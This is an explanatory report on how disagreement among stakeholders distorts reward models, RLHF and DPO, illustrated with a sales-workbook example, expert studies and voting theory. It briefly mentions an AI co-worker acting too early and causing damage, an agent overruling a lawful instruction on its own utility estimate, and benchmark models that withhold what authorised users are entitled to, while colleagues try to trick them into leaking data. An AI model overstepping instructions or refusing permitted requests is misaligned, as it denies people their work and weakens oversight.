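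An automatic score makes the same comparison. It measures how much the energy varies in the flattest band among those that stay close to the Fermi level along at least half of the diagram. The experts' majority choice matched the score's on 83% of the pairs where neither was tied. On average, two experts agreed on 86.5% of the pairs.

Okabe and colleagues then asked whether the experts departed from the score at random or in the same direction. If two experts each depart from the score on 20% of pairs, independently of each other, they should disagree with each other on 32% of pairs. Only the first expert departs on 16%, and only the second on another 16%. In 44 of the 45 possible pairings of the ten experts, the two disagreed less often than they would, given their individual rates, if their departures were independent.

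This could be because the experts share a standard or because everybody tends to make mistakes on the same hard comparisons. Okabe and colleagues therefore simulated voters who found some comparisons harder than others but shared no standard apart from the score. Between 4% and 9% of the simulations also produced 44 low pairings out of 45, so the count alone is weak evidence of a shared standard. The size of the difference is stronger evidence. Real experts disagreed with each other 7.5 percentage points less than predicted, compared with an average of 3.6 points for the simulated voters, and none of the 400 simulations reached 7.5 points. At least 80% of the experts' votes went against the score on six pairs, compared with an average of about half a pair in the simulations.

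Careless mistakes were too rare to explain how often the experts disagreed with the score. In a larger set of expert votes, 21% of the choices went against the score, but Okabe and colleagues estimated that only about 5% were mistakes. The experts seem to have valued bands that are flat along only part of the diagram, which the score doesn't count if the flat part is too short.

This is unmeasured quality, and a better verifier can capture it. Okabe and colleagues fitted a reward to the experts' choices and used it to guide a program that generates crystals. They also showed the 200 pairs to GPT-5.4, which can interpret images. On the 27 pairs where most experts disagreed with the score, its choice matched the majority's 25 times.

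However, the experts answered a narrow question, and the instructions defined "flatter" for them. They did not say which crystal they would rather spend a year studying, and they might have disagreed about that. Even on the narrow question, in 47.5% of the pairs, at least two experts chose different crystals. These disagreements could be mistakes, close calls or lasting differences, and the study did not aim to distinguish them.

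Okabe and colleagues' method of cleaning their training data also depends on experts sharing a standard. They excluded any expert who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, which removed one person. This rule is a sensible way to remove careless votes when everyone is judging flatness. But if nine analysts and one auditor compared workbooks A and C, it would probably remove the auditor, and the remaining votes would show near-perfect agreement.

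### Disagreement about how an agent should behave

The clearest signs that people want different things concern how the agent behaves. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and listed 75 qualities of a good co-worker. They then surveyed 1,534 employees, of whom 732 rated the qualities for a human colleague and 802 for an AI. Each person rated about half the qualities on a scale from "detrimental" to "essential".

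Employees were more divided over some qualities in an AI than over any quality in a person. The share who considered a quality very important or essential ranged from 38% to 96% for an AI and from 57% to 95% for a human. Choudhuri and colleagues called a quality contested if they could be statistically confident that more than 10% of people thought it unimportant or harmful in an AI. Of the 17 contested qualities, ten concerned warmth and recognition (such as empathy), six concerned influence over how people work together, and one was taking ownership of the result.

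Proactivity was among the contested qualities. Some interviewees wanted an AI to wait for instructions, while others wanted it to notice what they needed before they asked. One survey respondent described having to repair the damage after an AI acted too early. An agent that updates the sales workbook might also correct a date that looks wrong in a colleague's sheet. The verifier would accept the work with or without the correction, but one colleague would be grateful for it and another would want the agent to ask first.

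By contrast, none of the qualities concerning honesty, transparency and dependability were contested. For example, employees broadly agreed that an AI should say when it is uncertain. If a verifier does not check for this, the problem is unmeasured quality rather than conflicting preferences.

The survey measures what people say they want in general, and they may agree more about a particular result. Two people who rate proactivity differently may have different behaviour in mind, and might agree about the date in the colleague's sheet. A person's wishes can also depend on the situation. One interviewee wanted an AI to comfort her when she was sad but not when she was solving a problem, and an agent that knew the situation could satisfy both wishes. The researchers can also count a quality as contested even when nine people in ten value it. All the respondents worked for one technology company,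 and only about one in ten invited employees took part. The survey suggests that conflicting preferences about agents' behaviour are likely, but it doesn't measure how often two stakeholders would rank two acceptable results differently.

### A design that would separate the explanations

An experiment on the sales workbook could measure this much more directly. Independent checkers would first remove every workbook that fails the stated requirements, so that poor work isn't mistaken for a difference of opinion. Several analysts, managers and auditors would then compare the same pairs of workbooks and could declare a tie. They would have the information they normally have at work, including the source files, the deadline and the names of the people who will use the result. Frequent ties across all three groups would mean that the choice between the workbooks hardly matters.

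Some weeks later, the same people would judge the same pairs again without knowing that they were repeats. Okabe and colleagues used hidden repeats to check how consistently a person judged their generated crystals. Repeats show how much disagreement to expect from inconsistent judgment alone. If people reverse their own choices on 20% of pairs, two people with the same standards should also disagree on about 20%. If an analyst and an auditor disagree on 45%, mistakes and close calls cannot explain all of the disagreement.

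A separate test is needed to tell whether a judge's choice reflects missing information. The judges could choose once after seeing only the finished workbooks and again after receiving the full context. If an analyst objects to fixed values in workbook C but drops the objection when she learns that the workbook records a closed month, her first choice reflected missing information. The METR reviewers could similarly have judged each change before and after seeing the usual automated checks.

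Finally, the judges would read each other's reasons and choose again in private, so that nobody gives way to the manager. The auditor might point out that an accidental edit can change the totals in workbook A. If the analyst had overlooked this and now prefers C, she and the auditor agree about a defect that the verifier does not check. If she accepts that the risk is real but still wants A because she has to produce the same report next month, their preferences conflict. The evidence of a conflict would be stronger if most analysts sided with her and most auditors with the auditor, because individual carelessness would not divide people by job.

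Such an experiment is expensive, and Okabe and colleagues say they could afford ten votes per comparison only for a small set. Having ten judges compare 200 pairs, with one round of repeats, would take 4,000 judgments. At ten minutes each and the $120 an hour that Hua and Lian paid their experts, these would cost $80,000, before any extra rounds to test context and reasons. That is $400 per pair, which is within the usual price range for a single training task.

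## What comparisons teach a reward model

A company that paid for those 4,000 judgments could also train its agent on them. Developers already train language models on people's choices between pairs of results, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can teach an agent things that no verifier checks, such as to prefer a formula to a pasted number. But it reduces everyone's choices to one score per result, and when stakeholders want different things, the highest-scoring result can serve them worse on average than another would.

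### From choices to scores

Judges look at two results of the same task and choose one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each result a score s, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually start from a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. The score then serves as the reward r(y) in reinforcement learning.

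The formula gives each result one score regardless of who is judging, so it treats disagreement as error. If 60% of judges choose A over B, the fitted model scores A 0.41 higher than B for everyone and attributes the other 40% of choices to chance. That is reasonable if the judges share a standard and make more mistakes when two results are close.

### A majority that cares less

Suppose instead that 60% of people favour A by 2 units and 40% favour B by 4, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that person's own scores. People in the larger group choose A 88.1% of the time, and people in the smaller group choose it 1.8% of the time. Pooled together, the choices favour A:

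0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

The fitted model therefore scores A about 0.14 higher than B. But B's average utility is 0.4 higher than A's, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

The two measures disagree because σ flattens out. Someone who favours B by 4 already chooses it almost every time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. If the smaller group favoured B by 8 instead, B's average lead would grow from 0.4 to 2, but A would still win 52.9% of the choices. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), even A's lead of 0.14 in the original case multiplies the odds of A over B by more than a million.

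Less decisive judges would give a better answer in this case, because people who sometimes waver reveal how close a choice is for them. If everyone's choices responded half as strongly to their preferences, A's share would fall to 48.6% and B would get the higher score.

### Choices that go in a circle

In the workbook example, suppose that the analyst, the manager and the auditor compare every pair equally often and never make a mistake.

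| Contest | Analyst | Manager | Auditor | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B against C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| C against A | A | C | C | C, two to one |

No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The scores fit best when each workbook's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each workbook wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, or half overall, so the fitted scores are equal. The reward model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the judges split two to one on each. As a reward, these scores are no more useful than the check of the totals. Although the company has consulted all three stakeholders, the agent's choice among the workbooks still depends on the original model's habits.

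Occasional mistakes would again help. If each stakeholder chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point on the rating scale counting as one unit, A would beat B 57.5% of the time, B would beat C 57.2% of the time and C would beat A 66.4% of the time. The results would still form a cycle, but the fitted scores would now rank C first, B second and A last, the same order as their average ratings of 6.3, 6.0 and 5.7. The manager hardly minds whether she gets B or C, and the data would reflect this because she would often reverse her choice between them.

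### The voting rule inside the model

Both examples follow from a general result proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score. Under these assumptions, the fitted model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually gets. Since the model predicts more wins for options with higher scores, an option that wins more often overall must have a higher score.

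Borda count can fail to choose an option that a majority prefers to every alternative. In one example, 60% of people value option X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option Y is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, while everyone values option Z at 2. X is chosen 60% of the time against either alternative and has by far the highest average utility. But Y is chosen 40% of the time against X and 90% against Z, so its average is 65% to X's 60%, and the fitted model ranks Y first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

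Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that judges can gain by misreporting their preferences. If X's supporters all claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would drop to 35% and X would win. Employees may well think of doing this if they know their comparisons will train an agent the whole office has to use.

The outcome also depends on which comparisons the company collects. Suppose each pair consists of two workbooks produced by the model before training, which made A five times as often as C. Even if the three stakeholders never err, C now gets the highest score, because most of its comparisons are against A, which it beats two to one. If the model had mostly produced dashboards (B), A would have scored highest, because A beats B.

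In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to check how often this could matter. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%), but the top answer for only 136 (9%). However, the surveys measured public opinion rather than judgments of work.

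### What an even split leaves open

An even split between two workbooks may mean that every judge wavers, that two equal camps never waver, or that nobody has a preference and the form made them pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what the data can distinguish. For each pair, they define

- μ, the average leaning, from −1 if everyone always chooses B to +1 if everyone always chooses A
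- τ, persistent disagreement, which is the variance of people's individual leanings
- α, the share of answers that would be a tie, a refusal or "I can't compare these" if the form allowed it

If people with no preference pick at random when forced to choose, anonymous choices determine μ but only limit α and τ, with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For a 60–40 split, μ is 0.2 and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. Collecting more choices of the same kind does not narrow that range. This matters because wavering, indifference and two opposed camps call for different responses.

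Asking each person twice, as in the proposed workbook experiment, measures τ. If a choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, the product of a person's two scores is +1 when she repeats her choice and −1 when she reverses it. The average product minus μ² equals τ, because random wavering cancels out between the two answers but a stable leaning does not. τ is also twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person reverses her own choice. In the 60–40 example above, two people picked at random disagree 49.7% of the time and one person reverses her choice 14.0% of the time, so τ is about 0.71.

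Permission to abstain reveals α directly, since the company can count the abstentions. With both additions, all three quantities are known.

A judge who remembers her first answer will look more consistent than she is, because the method assumes her wavering is independent each time she answers. A stable difference between judges can also come from reading the instructions differently, and an abstention does not show whether the judge saw a tie or two results she could not compare. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary choices for each pair, far more than the ten that the crystal researchers could collect. τ also does not measure how much each camp cares. It would barely change if the smaller group favoured B by 8 instead of 4.

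Some methods try to detect hidden disagreement without repeated judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a mean and a spread for each answer instead of a single score, using data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful chatbot answer and others the less harmful one. The answers explained a 0.89 share of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two combined. A low share is a useful warning sign of disagreement, but the method assumes a particular shape for the spread, and careless judges would widen it too.

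### Learning the average utility

Anonymous choices are not enough to maximise average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations. In the first, half the people gain 3 units from B rather than A and the other half lose 1, so B is better by 1 on average. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so B is worse by 1 on average. If people choose without error, half of each population chooses A and half chooses B, so no method can tell the populations apart from these choices. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility result to people who make errors, for any continuous formula for their choice probabilities.

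Shirali and colleagues study direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model. DPO adjusts the policy until β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which serves as the score, predicts people's choices. They assume that people fall into types, that each type chooses by its own Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy can take any form. DPO then raises the probabilities of results in the order of their Borda counts, for the same reason as RLHF. It treats the average of people's choice probabilities as the choice probability of an average person. The two differ because σ is curved, and the difference grows with the variance of preferences between people. Shirali and colleagues estimate that variance from two choices by the same person and use it to correct DPO, which brings the policy closer to the best average but not exactly to it.

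A more demanding approach gets the average right by having every type judge every pair and training only on the pairs where all types agree. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, when all types agree, the odds that they chose A rather than B are the product of each type's odds, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their utility differences. But agreement can be very rare. If the analyst, manager and auditor compared A with C under this formula, they would agree about once in 7,200 rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no training objective of this direct kind can use the rounds where types disagree and still guarantee finding the best policy.

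The researchers also tried the approach on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with simulated judges who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on pooled choices ranked pairs in the same order as the average utility 89.6% of the time, and one trained on unanimous choices did so 93.9% of the time. With DPO, the figures were 67.4% for pooled choices and 71.7% for unanimous ones. To get unanimous labels, the researchers redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types of judge agreed, which a company can't do with real employees. The reward model trained on pooled choices did fairly well even though the researchers had given the judges conflicting preferences.

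### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the loss. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 5 means some population gets a fifth of the average utility it could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers A to B with probability σ(k(u_A − u_B)), where k measures how sharply choices respond to utility. Dividing the workbook ratings by ten to fit this scale makes k equal to 10.

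If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose that k = 10 and that 1% of people value X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 99% value X at 0 and Y at 0.002. Choices between X and Y then split almost evenly, although X's average utility is about five times Y's. If X is one of many options and the rest are like Y, comparisons can't identify it.

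The bounds in the other direction hold because σ, though curved, lies between two straight lines. If the probability of a choice were linear in utility, the pooled share would determine the average utility exactly. The distance between the two lines limits the error in estimating average utility from the pooled share.

With no limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, RLHF has a distortion of at least about k and at most a multiple of k². With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k, and if the two results in a pair are not drawn independently, it can be arbitrarily large whatever k is. Gölz and colleagues find that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps distortion at about k/2 in all these cases. This method optimizes for a policy that no other policy within the same limit would beat in most comparisons.

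These bounds are worst cases and don't predict the loss in an ordinary office. In the workbook example with occasional mistakes, RLHF picks C, which has the highest average rating, and loses nothing. The bounds also take average utility as the goal, and stakeholders may reasonably want a different aggregation rule.

### What people cannot write down

A company might avoid comparisons by asking its staff to write down what they want. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of a preference such written descriptions would miss. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments in seven fields, including programming, law, peer review and fiction. The judgments came from real decisions, such as whether a project merged a code change or whether readers voted for a story.

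Researchers trained three models for each of 42 tasks. The first used the results of automatic checks, the second added a language model's scores on written criteria, and the third added the texts themselves. They then measured how often each model ranked a text people preferred above one they had passed over, against 50% for guessing. If the second model reaches 70% and the third 80%, the checks and criteria together account for 20 of the 30 points above chance, or two thirds of what the third model can predict about people's preferences.

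By this measure, checks and written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in programming, mathematics, law and journalism, except in some programming tasks, where the share was as low as 72%. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%. Automatic checks alone captured 13% to 80%, depending on the task. Longer lists of criteria, better wording and stronger language models as judges did not close the gap. In texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, annotators often noticed clear writing, surprise or novelty, which are hard to define despite being easy to name.

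This is a good argument for learning from choices, and it fits the finding that written criteria made a model worse at imitating most of the experts who judged business proposals. But Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. Their measure also covers only what a model can predict for the group as a whole. They group personal preference with noise in the remainder, so none of their percentages would include the disagreement between the analyst and the auditor.

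### Where pooling works

Pooled comparisons are likely to work well for many of the qualities that matter in office work. If everyone ranks the results in the same order, the fitted scores follow that order, even if some people care far more than others. This is because the better result is more likely to beat any given rival, whoever is judging, and so has a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for people who sometimes disagree. The fitted order matches average utility as long as individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same symmetric pattern for every option. Careless mistakes may meet these conditions, but an auditor's steady dislike of dashboards does not, because it affects only some of the options.

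Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, give an example of pooling that works in practice. They asked scientists to rate research ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 responded. For biology and social science, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. The best general-purpose reward models were close to chance. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time, though they were judging finished papers rather than ideas.

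Bao and colleagues conclude that scientific fields share a core set of standards. The model was trained on ratings of novelty, feasibility and the probability that an idea was true. When asked whether they would adopt an idea, scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, so two scientists with different research would favour different ideas. Stakeholders may likewise agree about which workbook is easier to trace but disagree about which one they want.

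Where Bao and colleagues had plenty of data from one field, a model trained on that field did slightly better than a model trained on all fields. A company could run a similar check by fitting separate models to the choices of its analysts, managers and auditors, then comparing each with the pooled model on new choices by the same group. If there is enough data and the separate models predict no better, pooling has probably lost little. But if the auditors' model predicts auditors' choices much better than the pooled model does, the jobs disagree in a way the pooled score doesn't show.

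## Choosing one result for several people

Suppose the company fits separate models to its analysts' and auditors' choices and learns that the two groups want different workbooks. For some work it could give each group its own version. But both groups share the monthly sales workbook, so at least one of them won't get the version it prefers. The company needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Even if the company knows exactly what everyone wants, different reasonable rules can produce different workbooks.

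### Four rules and three workbooks

| | A: live formulas | B: dashboard | C: fixed values with change log |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average rating | 5.67 | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Majority contests won | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Favourite of | Analyst | Manager | Auditor |

If the company maximises average utility, it chooses C. The analyst, who rates C at 1, then has to start again every month. The choice also depends on how the company compares her ratings with her colleagues'. If each of her points counted for a quarter more than one of theirs, A would have the highest average.

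If the company protects whoever does worst, it chooses B, because B's lowest rating, the auditor's 4, is higher than the lowest rating of any other option. This rule ignores the size of everyone else's gains and losses. Moving from C to B raises the analyst's rating by four points and the manager's by one, but lowers the auditor's by six.

Majority voting doesn't produce a winner, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same cycle left the fitted reward model with three equal scores. The company could hold two rounds, but then the order of the votes would determine the winner, because the option left out of the first round always wins. For example, if the first vote is between A and B, A wins it and then loses to C.

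Finally, the company can let one person decide. This always produces an answer without comparing one person's preferences with another's, but the answer is always that person's favourite.

More elaborate voting rules can break a cycle, but they can pick different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in a cycle. Borda count, instant runoff (which removes the option with the fewest first places) and ranked pairs (which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle) each elect a different option. None of these rules can choose among the workbooks, because the three rankings are symmetrical and every count ends in a tie.

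### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these difficulties have no perfect solution. Suppose that at least two people, but a finite number, each rank at least three options, and that a rule turns their rankings into a group ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
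- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.

Pairwise majority voting violates transitivity, as in the workbook example. Borda count violates independence. If each stakeholder gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, all three workbooks get three points. If the manager then moves A above C, so that her ranking is B, A, C, A has four points and B still has three. Her favourite, B, now loses to A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A against B.

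The theorem shows that every rule must break a condition for some combination of rankings, but not necessarily for the rankings a particular group has. With two options, majority voting meets all the other conditions, and it often works with three. For example, the auditor rates A at 5 and B at 4. If she swapped those ratings, B would beat both of the other workbooks and the cycle would disappear.

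Arrow's result also concerns rankings alone. A ranking of A, B, C does not show whether the analyst slightly prefers A to C or would resign if C were chosen. Averaging ratings avoids Arrow's result by using the strength of each preference, but the ratings have to be comparable between people. If each person's ratings show only how her own gains compare with one another, the impossibility remains.

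Arrow also did not show that every compromise is arbitrary or unfair. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that, to avoid dictatorship, a group should relax independence and let other options affect how it ranks A and B. That seems a minor drawback for a company choosing among three workbooks.

### The argument for adding up utilities

Another economist, John Harsanyi, gave an argument for weighted sums in 1955 that starts from choices under risk. Suppose each stakeholder ranks gambles by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the company does the same, with a utility function W of its own. And suppose that whenever all n stakeholders are indifferent between two gambles, the company is too. Harsanyi proved that the company's utility for a result y must then have the form

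W(y) = w₁·u₁(y) + w₂·u₂(y) + … + wₙ·uₙ(y) + c

where uᵢ is stakeholder i's utility, wᵢ is a fixed weight and c is a constant. The indifference condition means that the company's value for a gamble can depend only on the stakeholders' expected utilities. Mixing two gambles half and half puts every stakeholder's expected utility midway between its two values, and the company's too. The same holds for any other mixture, and only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this.

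Protecting the worst-off breaks these assumptions. Suppose the workbook ratings also describe how the stakeholders judge gambles. A coin toss between A and C gives the analyst an expected rating of 5.5, the manager 5 and the auditor 7.5. The lowest of these is 5, above B's lowest rating of 4. So the company would rather toss the coin than choose B, even though it ranks B above both A and C, which is inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

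Peter Diamond, also an economist, objected in 1967 that such a preference can be sensible, because a coin toss gives people a fair chance. Fairness may depend on how a group chooses as well as on what it gets. The company could toss the coin once and keep the winning format, so it would not have to change the layout every month to be fair.

Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. If the company doubles all the analyst's utilities and halves her weight, the sum stays the same, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning without a common unit of utility. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can establish such a unit. The analyst would make the same choices, even between gambles, if all her utilities were twice as large. How consistently she chooses is not a reliable guide either, since she may be consistent because she is careful, not because she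 cares a lot.

A common fix is to rescale each person's ratings so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. On this scale C still comes first, with a total of 1.86 against 1.44 for B and 1.17 for A. But rescaling treats someone who opens the file once a year as if she had as much at stake as someone who works in it every day.

People do often make rough comparisons. If C gave the analyst an extra day's work every month and A gave the auditor an extra hour once a year, few managers would hesitate to choose A. Such comparisons can settle cases where the difference is large, but C's lead of a third of a point over B is too small to rely on.

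Asking for ratings also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 when two others give it a 6. By reporting 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. They don't recommend either rule outright. The median protects against this exaggeration only when people rate a single response. Among the workbooks, for example, C has the highest median, 8. If the analyst claims to value B at 10 instead of 5, B's median rises from 5 to 9 and she gets B instead of C.

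### Putting a rule into training

Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose the aggregation rule openly, instead of letting it follow from how a reward model is fitted. Developers could ask a jury to rank the same set of results, combine the rankings with a chosen rule, and train the reward model on the combined ranking. Or they could train a model to predict each person's ratings from facts about that person, such as their job, and use it to simulate a representative group of stakeholders. The reward would then be the average of the simulated ratings, or some other combination of them.

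The company could also leave the policy unchanged and choose a result when the agent delivers its work. The agent would produce many workbooks, the simulated stakeholders would vote on them, and the company would receive the winning one. This makes the rule for choosing easy to change later, but it relies on good predictions of what an auditor wants. Lin and colleagues' model of business experts matched some of them far better than others, and a vote among badly predicted stakeholders could be worse than asking one real person. Conitzer and colleagues propose these methods but report no experiments on them.

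They also warn about near-copies, which chatbots often produce. Suppose the agent writes a second workbook with formulas that everyone ranks just below A. Under Borda count, the three-way tie becomes a win for A, with six points to five for C and four for B. If nobody can tell the two apart and they share their points, C wins. Either way, adding a near-copy of A breaks the tie between three quite different workbooks.

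A limited reward model can even rank one result above another when every person prefers the second. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for models that score each result by a weighted sum of fixed features and are fitted by the Bradley–Terry method or any of a wide range of similar methods.

The proof uses six results with two features, which for workbooks could be the number of live formulas and the detail of the change log. Most people like formulas and care even more about the log, while a minority dislikes formulas. Workbook P has slightly fewer formulas than Q and a slightly better log. Everyone prefers P, the majority because of its log and the minority because it has fewer formulas. But the choices among the other workbooks fit a model that favors formulas, as the majority does, and gives the log almost no weight, so it ranks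 Q above P.

A fully flexible reward model would not make this mistake, because Borda count respects unanimous preferences. Real reward models lie somewhere in between.

Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that avoids the failure. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the result that wins the most majority contests, as long as the model can represent the ranking and the ranking breaks no unanimous preference. The rule also follows the majority on every pair whenever the model can represent such a ranking. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach, with an algorithm that broke these two requirements less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preferences. Neither method would help with the workbooks, because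 there is no unanimous preference to respect and each workbook wins one contest.

### Who counts

All of these rules require a list of the people whose preferences count. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system affects. When there are too many people to ask, developers could consult a representative sample, or let people elect or appoint others to speak for them. For the sales workbook, the list would include the manager who requested it, the employer, the analyst who has to work with it, and outsiders such as investors who rely on the figures.

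Voting rules normally treat everyone alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers may have reasons to depart from this, for example to give experienced evaluators more weight. That makes sense for judging whether a total is traceable, but less sense for deciding whether the analyst or the auditor should do the extra work, because experience does not make one person's time more valuable than another's.

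Outsiders such as investors may need a different kind of protection, because if their interests get a small weight in a sum, enough convenience for the staff can always outweigh them. A company can instead treat its duty to investors as a limit and reject every workbook that hides a correction, however much the staff like it.

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) combine weights and limits in their design for an AI agent that manages other workers. The agent serves one human stakeholder, whose priorities among cost, speed and quality can change during the work, and some constraints must always hold. The researchers worry that it could keep giving the tedious tasks to the same people. They suggest building fairness into its objective, for instance by requiring that nobody would prefer a colleague's share of the work.

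An agent may violate a constraint even when it is written down. Masters and colleagues tested managers based on GPT-5, a model from 2025, on 20 simulated workflows. A manager that assigned every task at the start scored 0.50 out of 1 for achieving goals and 0.48 for respecting constraints. One that reasoned about each step scored 0.31 for goals and 0.59 for constraints.

### When the employer has decided

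There is a strong case that this voting is unnecessary at work, because the employer pays for the workbook, answers for its contents and has the right to direct the people who use it. If the employer instructs the agent to produce fixed values and a change log, A and B no longer meet the requirements, and the agent should deliver C. The analyst may dislike this, but she accepted a job in which other people make such decisions, and the employer can give her more time or a separate planning file.

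An instruction also has practical advantages over a vote because it's predictable, the employer can change it, and everyone knows whom to complain to. In Arrow's terms, letting one person decide is a dictatorship, but this one covers only the format of a workbook and lasts only as long as the company leaves that person in charge. An agent that overruled a lawful instruction because it estimated that B had higher average utility would be much harder to hold to account.

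I think this settles most cases where the employer has given a clear and legitimate instruction. But many instructions, such as "Prepare the monthly sales workbook", could be met by A, B or C. The agent can ask which one to produce, and should if the choice matters and the answer is likely to apply for months. During training there is often nobody to ask, and the developer may be preparing one agent for thousands of employers, none of whom has chosen its default.

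Authority can also be divided. If the heads of sales and finance have equal standing and want different workbooks, deferring to the employer does not settle which of them the agent should obey. They could refer the matter to someone above them, divide the decisions between them or agree on a voting rule. The manager who requests the workbook may have authority over its layout but not over the company's record-keeping policy. Seniority also does not make an instruction to conceal a correction from the auditor legitimate. The agent therefore needs to know which decisions each person may make, not just who is senior to whom.

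### Testing agents that serve several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested whether 26 language models can follow stated rules of authority. They describe the agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities within a set of permitted actions. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, fixes the weights and permissions in advance, so it measures whether models obey explicit rules, not whether they can find a fair compromise.

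It has three parts. In the first, two to ten users give instructions, and those from the user with the higher authority level prevail in any conflict. 304 scenarios test which requests the model accepts, and another 1,298 test whether it carries out the instructions correctly. In the second part's 216 scenarios, the model may share confidential information only with authorised users, some of whose colleagues try to trick it. In the third part, the model has to arrange a meeting in each of 216 scenarios. In half of them, it learns some people's availability only if it asks.

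| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

These four models had the highest averages, and all scores are out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it failed to give about four in ten authorised users what they were entitled to. Even the best model at arranging meetings failed to arrange them a fifth of the time.

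Yang and colleagues report that conflict between users makes models worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the instructions were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. In a control experiment, the researchers gave four older models only the instructions of a user with top authority. This raised the scores of the two weaker models by 5.8 and 11.0 points, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 7.1 points. These results cast some doubt on conflict as the explanation, since the instructions in the conflict scenarios may simply have been harder for the latter two models.

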